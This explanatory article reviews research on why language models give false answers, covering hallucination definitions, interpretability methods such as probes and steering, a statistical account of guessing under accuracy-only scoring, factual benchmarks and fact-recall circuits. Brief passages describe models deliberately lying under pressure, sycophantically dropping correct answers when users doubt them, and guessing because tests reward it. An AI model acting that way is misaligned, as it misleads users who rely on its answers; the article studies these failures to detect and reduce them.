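# Why language models give untruthful answers, and whether understanding their neurons can make them more reliable

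## What an untruthful answer is and what a neuron does

Large language models, which run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers usually call a false answer from a model a *hallucination*, meaning a plausible answer that is wrong or unsupported, but they use the word loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Elsewhere it also covered faulty reasoning, departures from a supplied document and answers that openly express doubt. A model *abstains* when it declines to answer or outputs that it does not know, which does not count as an untruthful answer.

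Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so nobody can look up in its code why it gave a false answer. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out by studying the model's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such work back to the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected small language networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers do this partly because knowing which internal process produced a falsehood may help them detect or prevent the next one.

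### Four routes to the same wrong answer

When asked "The Java Trench is part of which ocean?", a model might answer "Pacific Ocean", although the trench is in the Indian Ocean. This wrong answer could have at least four causes.

The model may lack the fact because its training text rarely or never mentioned the trench. "Pacific" is then a plausible continuation, since the best-known deep trenches are in the Pacific.

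In other cases, the model holds the fact but fails to retrieve it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure with the same question. Mistral-7B-v0.3, a small open model, answered "Indian Ocean" when the prompt contained three ordinary questions with their answers. It answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt contained one such example and an instruction to be factual and precise, although nothing in that prompt was false or misleading.

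A model may also have learned the fact but repeat a mistake from the user or the context, as when the user writes "I'm fairly sure it's the Pacific" or pastes in a document containing the error. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a model adopting false claims about Marie Curie from its prompt and of a model dropping a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. Agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates factual sycophancy from agreement on matters of opinion, where there is no true answer. The representations of the two kinds looked fairly unified in Gemma-3-12B-IT and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

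Finally, the model may mislead deliberately. For example, when drafting publicity for a survey company, it might write that the site is in the Pacific because the company's investors believe so, even though it would otherwise answer "Indian". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. "Belief" here means only the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. By this definition, a lie can be true. If a model consistently answers "Pacific" when asked neutrally but writes "Indian" under pressure, it has lied, even though the site is in the Indian Ocean.

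Intent is hard to establish. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, ask for functional evidence that a model has an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would serve it, and chooses its output on that basis. In the MASK test, Ren and colleagues build intent into the scenarios by writing prompts in which a false statement would plausibly deceive someone, and they do not check for it case by case. A model that contradicts its belief in such a scenario may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may just be doing what the prompt seems to call for. The second possibility is hard to tell from yielding.

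### Why the answer does not show its cause

All four processes produce the same two words. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, the false claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. A model could make that claim out of ignorance, from a trained habit of agreement, or because of an objective such as keeping the user engaged. The model's confidence is not enough to identify the cause either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) isolates cases in which a model can answer a question correctly but, under another prompt, answers it wrongly with certainty above a set threshold.

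Asking a question several times gives a better indication of whether a model knows the answer. Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times. They counted a fact as known if every answer was right and as unknown if none was, and excluded the rest. They then changed the prompt and looked for errors on the known facts. When the prompt included an instruction to be factual, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4% to 12% of these questions wrong. When it included three wrong answers, they got 11% to 24% wrong. The category of errors despite knowledge therefore includes both failed recall and yielding to context. Adding a request for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on model and setting, but at most about 3% of the errors on unknown ones.

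Kim and colleagues use a more generous test, which counts knowledge as accessible if the model gives a single correct answer under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting. Their labels settle after about ten paraphrases but still depend on the prompts tried, since another paraphrase can change a question from "inaccessible" to "accessible", though never the reverse. A model may also pass by luck, because one that guesses among the world's oceans will eventually name the right one, even though Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases gave away no extra information about the answer. For the median question that passed, a Gemma model answered correctly on only 17% of 30 paraphrases, and a Llama model on 13%. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model really knows something.

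### Inside a transformer

Studying a model's internal workings requires its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish these numbers, and mostly from models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 *layers*. Each layer has two parts. The first consists of several *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and all earlier ones, then combines their information in those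 proportions. This is how information about "Java" can reach the position of "Trench", and later the position where the answer begins. The second part, the *feed-forward layer* (also called the MLP), works on each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, it often transforms information and retrieves facts.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. The result is a running sum, the *residual stream*, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

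r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the attention heads add and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, and starts again with the longer text. "Pacific" comes out because its score ended up above that of "Indian", and that score is a sum to which many components have contributed.

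### One neuron with numbers

A *neuron* is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Many current models use a gated design, in which the layer takes in a vector x and computes

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Here W_gate and W_up are matrices of weights, σ is a fixed curve that the layer applies to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list z has one entry per neuron, and that entry is the neuron's *activation*. The layer's output is W_down z. Written out column by column, this is

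W_down z = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where dⱼ is the j-th column of W_down. Training fixes these columns, so the input changes only the activations. Whatever the text, neuron j can add only some multiple of the one vector dⱼ.

In a toy model whose residual stream has two numbers, a neuron has the row (2, 0) in W_gate, the row (−1, 1) in W_up, and the output vector (0.5, −1). As in the Llama 3 models, σ is SiLU, which multiplies a number u by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

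With the input x = (1, 2), the gate gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, which SiLU turns into about 1.76. The other row gives −1 + 2 = 1. The activation is 1.76 × 1 = 1.76, so the neuron adds 1.76 × (0.5, −1) = (0.88, −1.76) to the stream. With x = (1, 3), the activation doubles to 3.52 and the contribution doubles to (1.76, −3.52). With x = (−1, 0), the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is −0.24 and the neuron adds a small vector in the opposite direction, (−0.12, 0.24).

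Suppose the first number in the stream is the score for "Pacific", the second is the score for "Indian", and no later layer changes them. For the first input, this neuron alone increases the lead of "Pacific" over "Indian" by 2.64 points. In a real model, later layers transform the sum before it becomes scores, so a neuron's effect on the scores is harder to work out than its contribution to the stream. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a label such as "the Pacific neuron" can be misleading.

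### Tools for reading and changing activations

A model doesn't have to store a piece of information in a single neuron. A *direction* is a line in the space of activations, usually involving many neurons, along which some property varies. A common way to find one is to average the activations for two groups of inputs, such as those that lead to true answers and those that lead to false ones, and subtract one average from the other. A *sparse autoencoder feature* is a direction that an auxiliary network learns without labels. This auxiliary network is trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of directions, with a penalty for using many at once, so that ideally each direction represents something recognisable.

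A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting the difference in accuracy.

*Ablation* and *steering* change activations while the model runs. Ablating a neuron means setting its activation to zero or to its average. Zeroing the toy neuron removes (0.88, −1.76) from the stream. If its average activation were 0.5, setting it to that average would mean the neuron still adds (0.25, −0.5). Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Steering aims to change the model's output, typically by adding a multiple of some direction to the stream or by scaling chosen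 neurons up or down.

Researchers usually report an *AUROC* for probes and other detectors, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of false answers gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two true answers 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so someone still has to choose the score at which the detector flags an answer.

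### Reading, causing, improving

Three claims about an internal signal are easy to confuse. The first is that researchers can *read* it, meaning that a probe can use it to predict whether the answer will be false. The second is that it *causes* something, meaning that changing it changes the output. The third is that changing it *improves* the output, meaning that the change fixes more errors than it creates.

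The toy model's stream could also hold a third number, equal to 1 when the question names an obscure place and 0 otherwise. Because the model errs mostly on obscure places, a probe on this number would predict errors well. But if every later weight applied to the number were zero, setting it to 0 or 100 would change no answers, so editing it could not correct the errors it predicts.

The neuron from the worked example affects which answer the model gives, but removing it does not make the model more accurate on balance. Suppose "Pacific" leads "Indian" by 2 points on the Java Trench question and by 2.5 points on a question about the Mariana Trench, which is in the Pacific. Ablating the neuron reduces the lead by 2.64 points, so the model answers "Indian" to both questions. This corrects its answer about the Java Trench but makes its answer about the Mariana Trench wrong.

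Real models show the same gaps, though less cleanly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that later layers may be unable to use information that a probe can decode. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this by breaking down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that both relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Most of what the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's answers, though more than random features did.

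*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports less direct evidence from a probe that detects corrupted values, such as a wrong unit. Removing the corrupted value cut the probe's firing rate from 96–100% to 32–39% without a proportional gain in accuracy. This suggests that a signal a probe can read may not affect the model's answer, but it doesn't prove it, because the intervention changed the input and not the activations. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't prove that the signal is unused either, because transformers often carry the same information along several routes.

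Even when a model's activations can be read very accurately, any improvement in its answers has to be measured separately. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Some of that may be an artefact, because a single physician had invented 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only told invented text from real messages would already score about 0.83. Still, there was a large gap between how well the probe separated the cases and how much steering improved the answers. The best attempt, a strong push along a direction computed from caught and missed cases, corrected 19 of the 79 misses and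 spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength it corrected 5 and spoiled 5, while a random direction corrected 7.

Steering with sparse autoencoder features corrected none of the 79, and steering with random features changed nothing either. The autoencoder was hardly sparse, with about 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on an average token. The failure may therefore be due more to a weak intervention than to the features themselves.

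## Why training rewards confident guesses

A model that has never learned which ocean holds the Java Trench could answer "I don't know", but it often names an ocean anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a statistical account of why. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

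Language models are trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and the result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every document were accurate, and that these falsehoods persist through post-training because most tests of language models reward guessing.

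### From generating statements to judging them

The first part of the argument compares generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid or an error, which is the paper's *Is-It-Valid* task. "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is judged valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

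Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

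The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. An error that the judge wrongly accepts appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of the training text. A well-calibrated model then puts about 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. There are |V| valid statements, and each one below the threshold has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability and errors account for the rest.

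The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as it is for a birthday about which the model has no information. Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 dates, one of them correct, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_IIV is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

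The bound is informative only when errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text usually gives dates, its δ is close to 1 and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. Whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to find easy improvements like this. Post-training does not favour calibration in this way, so the bound applies to base models but not necessarily to the assistants built from them.

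### Facts that appear only once

Some statements are harder to judge than others. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues therefore study an idealised case in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, with only one way to phrase it. For a model trained on N examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

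err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may have memorised the facts it saw only once, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. They matter because they help estimate how much it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of 100 birthday notices are for people who appear only once, the chance that the next notice is for someone new is also about 20%. The other terms in the formula can be large, so with a million examples, a singleton rate of 20% only guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, even at perfect calibration. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19%.

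Training text repeats the names of country capitals constantly, and models rarely get them wrong, which fits the theory. References to books and articles fit less well. Most titles should appear several times, because authors publicise their work, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*. They point out that a lower bound doesn't rule out further errors, and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. They class such failures as errors of a *poor model*, along with miscounting letters, which is hard for a model that reads text as tokens. This reply is reasonable, but it means the singleton rate explains only some hallucinations. To explain the others, researchers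 need to know how models store and retrieve facts.

### Marking schemes that favour guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but the second part of the argument is that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, for example, guessing scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0.

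Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The penalty must be t/(1 − t) points to make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.75, that is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects.) The same guess, with a 20% chance of being right, now scores an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75% confidence, guessing and abstaining both score an average of 0.

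Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its scale may still place that response below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite making nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI's post introducing the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives somewhat different figures from an earlier run, with the same ranking.

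When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count, it almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it correctly answered about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered before. The model had therefore tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right.

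The researchers tested the incentive more directly on four stronger models. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the same check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

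Stating the rules was not enough to make the models cautious, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by never answering. The study shows that accuracy-based tests favour models that guess. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from those tests, because it didn't train any model under different marking schemes. With GPT-5-mini, the developer accepted lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a further limitation, that real users rarely state how serious a mistake would be.

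### The missing internal step

The proofs treat a model as a table of probabilities, so they would hold for any architecture. They show that a calibrated base model must put some probability on false dates, but not which computation makes an assistant write "15 June" when it could have abstained. GPT-5-mini's abstentions suggest that some internal signal separates questions it can answer from those it can't. The theory doesn't identify this signal or explain why it sometimes fails to stop an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) proposes a circuit for the choice between answering and abstaining.

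The singleton argument also applies only to the first of the four routes to a wrong answer, in which the model lacks the fact. It cannot explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues found on facts the model knew. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues found that base models already contain neurons whose activity predicts hallucinated answers, which fits the claim that the problem begins in pretraining.

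### Is hallucination inevitable?

Other researchers had already argued that no language model can avoid hallucinating. The best-known proof is by Xu and colleagues (2024). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it as showing that the output of any computable language model will conflict with some computable "ground truth", whatever the model's design, training data or prompts. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem and describes an earlier argument that a model can't reliably detect its own hallucinations, because that would amount to solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

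*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that Xu and colleagues count every kind of error as a hallucination, and that a model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know". It still concludes that hallucination is inevitable in an open world, where new cases may differ from anything the model has encountered.

Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. They prove that, with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because infinitely many inputs can still come up very rarely. A model that failed only on questions over a million words long would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would notice.

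Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so a general proof of inevitability has to count abstentions as failures. But the program can check whether its database contains an answer, while a language model has to estimate whether its answer is correct. A model that abstains whenever it is uncertain will also withhold many correct answers. Its usefulness as an assistant therefore depends partly on how many correct answers it withholds to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

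### Error rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this trade-off with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one and abstaining carries no penalty.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterwards that four of 40 models had positive scores and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models had mastered.

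The "hallucination rate" that the company also publishes is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it leaves out the questions a model got right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained or answered only partly on the remaining 37%. A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. In September the lowest, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. This fits a point in OpenAI's post that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

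More capable models give more correct answers, but not always fewer confident errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than four times Gemini 4 Carbon's share. If each error subtracted 3 points, Fable would score about 2 and Gemini about 45, although either model might abstain more if told the penalty. The gaps were just as wide in June 2026, when the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) collected the company's hallucination rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 had 28%, though GPT-5.5 scored only four points higher on a general index of ability.

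Developers' own reports, called *system cards*, are harder to compare. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. But the cards do record some setbacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

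## How a model recalls a fact and decides whether to answer

A model has to retrieve a fact from its weights to complete the sentence "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". A model trained as an assistant may instead decline to answer. Researchers have partly traced both processes, starting with recall in two small models that predate ChatGPT.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a method called *causal tracing* to find which of a model's internal vectors matter most when it recalls a fact. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

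The method runs the model three times. In the first, clean run, the researchers record the vector at every layer and token. In the second, corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they add the noise again but reset one vector, at one layer and one token, to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information the model needs for the answer.

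The noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of this effect. Restoring their contributions at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

As a further check, the researchers restored a vector in a low layer but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The restored vector then lost its effect, but kept it when they held the attention outputs instead. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream at the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the final token.

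### From the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the information along this route in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, each on about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly, and found three steps.

First, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. The researchers showed this by converting intermediate vectors into word scores as if each were the model's final output, a technique called the *logit lens*. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced this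 share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Second, attention carries information about the relation, here "is owned by", to the final token. Third, in later layers, attention carries information from the subject. The researchers established this order by preventing the final token from attending to chosen words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the name had its greatest effect in later layers, where it reduced the probability by up to 60%. The vector at the final token therefore reflects the relation before attention retrieves information about Beats Music.

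This third step selects one fact from many. For 68% of the questions, at least one attention layer sent the final token an output in which the eventual answer ranked first. Feed-forward layers produced such an output for 31% of the questions. In the subject's vector, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average. Each time a layer adds an output that ranks the answer first to the stream, the score of "Apple" rises relative to other words.

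The logit lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers, and information can also reach the final token indirectly. Still, the three steps have held up better than the idea that facts are stored in particular middle layers. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers also contribute facts, and that the weights of some attention heads link a subject directly to its answer. They also cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues, who changed facts by editing weights outside the locations where earlier methods indicated the facts were stored. So causal tracing can show where information passes during a computation without showing where an edit would work.

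Model families also differ in how they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-based models, but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

### Rare subjects and misleading associations

Recall can fail at the first step if the model has little information about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 fill-in-the-blank questions. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an *associated* hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and an *unassociated* one otherwise.

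Unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of LLaMA's errors. For example, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". In unassociated hallucinations, the vector for the subject's name was slightly shorter than usual, less information passed from it to the final token, and the model spread its probability over many possible answers. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 5% were correct. For the most viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 52% were correct.

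An associated hallucination can occur even when recall appears to work normally. In the researchers' example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the same association that helps the model correctly say where he studied can lead it to give the wrong birthplace.

Inside LLaMA, associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall. This is partly because the researchers selected answers that depended heavily on attention to the name when they sorted the errors. But corrupting the vectors at the name or at the final token also affected both kinds of answer in similar ways, and the researchers had not used this test to sort the errors.

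This makes such errors hard to detect from a model's activations. Probes on LLaMA's activations separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. When the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33%.

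Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may be common in practice, because people often ask about well-known subjects. But even among the most viewed subjects, these errors made up 14% of answers, less than half the share of unassociated errors. The test also shows only that an answer depended on the subject's name. The model may have held the correct fact and had a stronger association override it, or it may have lacked the fact and fallen back on the nearest association.

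### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require the model to recall one fact to look up another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first retrieve "Texas" and then "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, takes both steps internally but also uses a more direct route. When they suppressed its internal representation of Texas and activated the one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

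A model may have stored both facts and still fail to combine them. Its layers run once per token, in a fixed order. If "Texas" emerges only in a late layer, the earlier layers that could have supplied facts about Texas have already run. *CaKE* (2025) examined such failures and found that the intermediate answer, if it appeared at all, typically appeared too late to be useful, at around layer 21 in Llama 3 and layer 13 or 14 in Qwen2.5. This supports the "hopping too late" explanation from Biran and colleagues (2024). *CaKE* also suggests that the intermediate answer is sometimes present but too weak to trigger the second lookup.

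*Back Attention* (2025) describes a related error, in which the model gives the intermediate answer as its final one. In the Dallas example, it would answer "Texas" because the late layers that receive information about Texas strengthen "Texas" more than "Austin".

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models look up the intermediate answers layer by layer, and proved that a model using this method needs more layers as the number of steps grows. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) located the handover between two steps at layer 5 of a model trained for the experiment. A model can avoid running out of layers by writing down the intermediate answer, because all the layers run again for the next token.

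### A default of declining

An assistant should decline to answer when it recalls nothing useful. To find out what changes inside a model when it declines, Lindsey and colleagues compared two responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to a name it had no information about. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual format of a conversation with an assistant, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

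The researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million learned features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated or suppressed which others and drew the result as an *attribution graph*. This graph describes the substitute, so they tested the graph's predictions by changing activations in the original model.

In the Batkin graph, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, and also from features for unfamiliar names. The researchers concluded that the model declines by default.

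When the user asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers then activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, which made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

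Other tests supported this account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

### When a familiar name misleads

A system like this can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model declined to answer.

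Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them substantially increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. None was active on the Batson prompt, and activating them there made the model invent an answer.

We can illustrate how this could happen with made-up numbers. Suppose the model declines whenever its "can't answer" signal exceeds 1, and the signal starts at 3 for every question. Recognising Jordan subtracts 3, recognising Karpathy subtracts 2.2, and Batson's name subtracts nothing. The signals are 0 for Jordan, 0.8 for Karpathy and 3 for Batson, so the model declines only the last question. In this example, the signal doesn't depend on whether the model can name one of Karpathy's papers. Once the signal is low enough, the model gives the most plausible title it can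 retrieve, and a famous paper in Karpathy's field is a reasonable guess.

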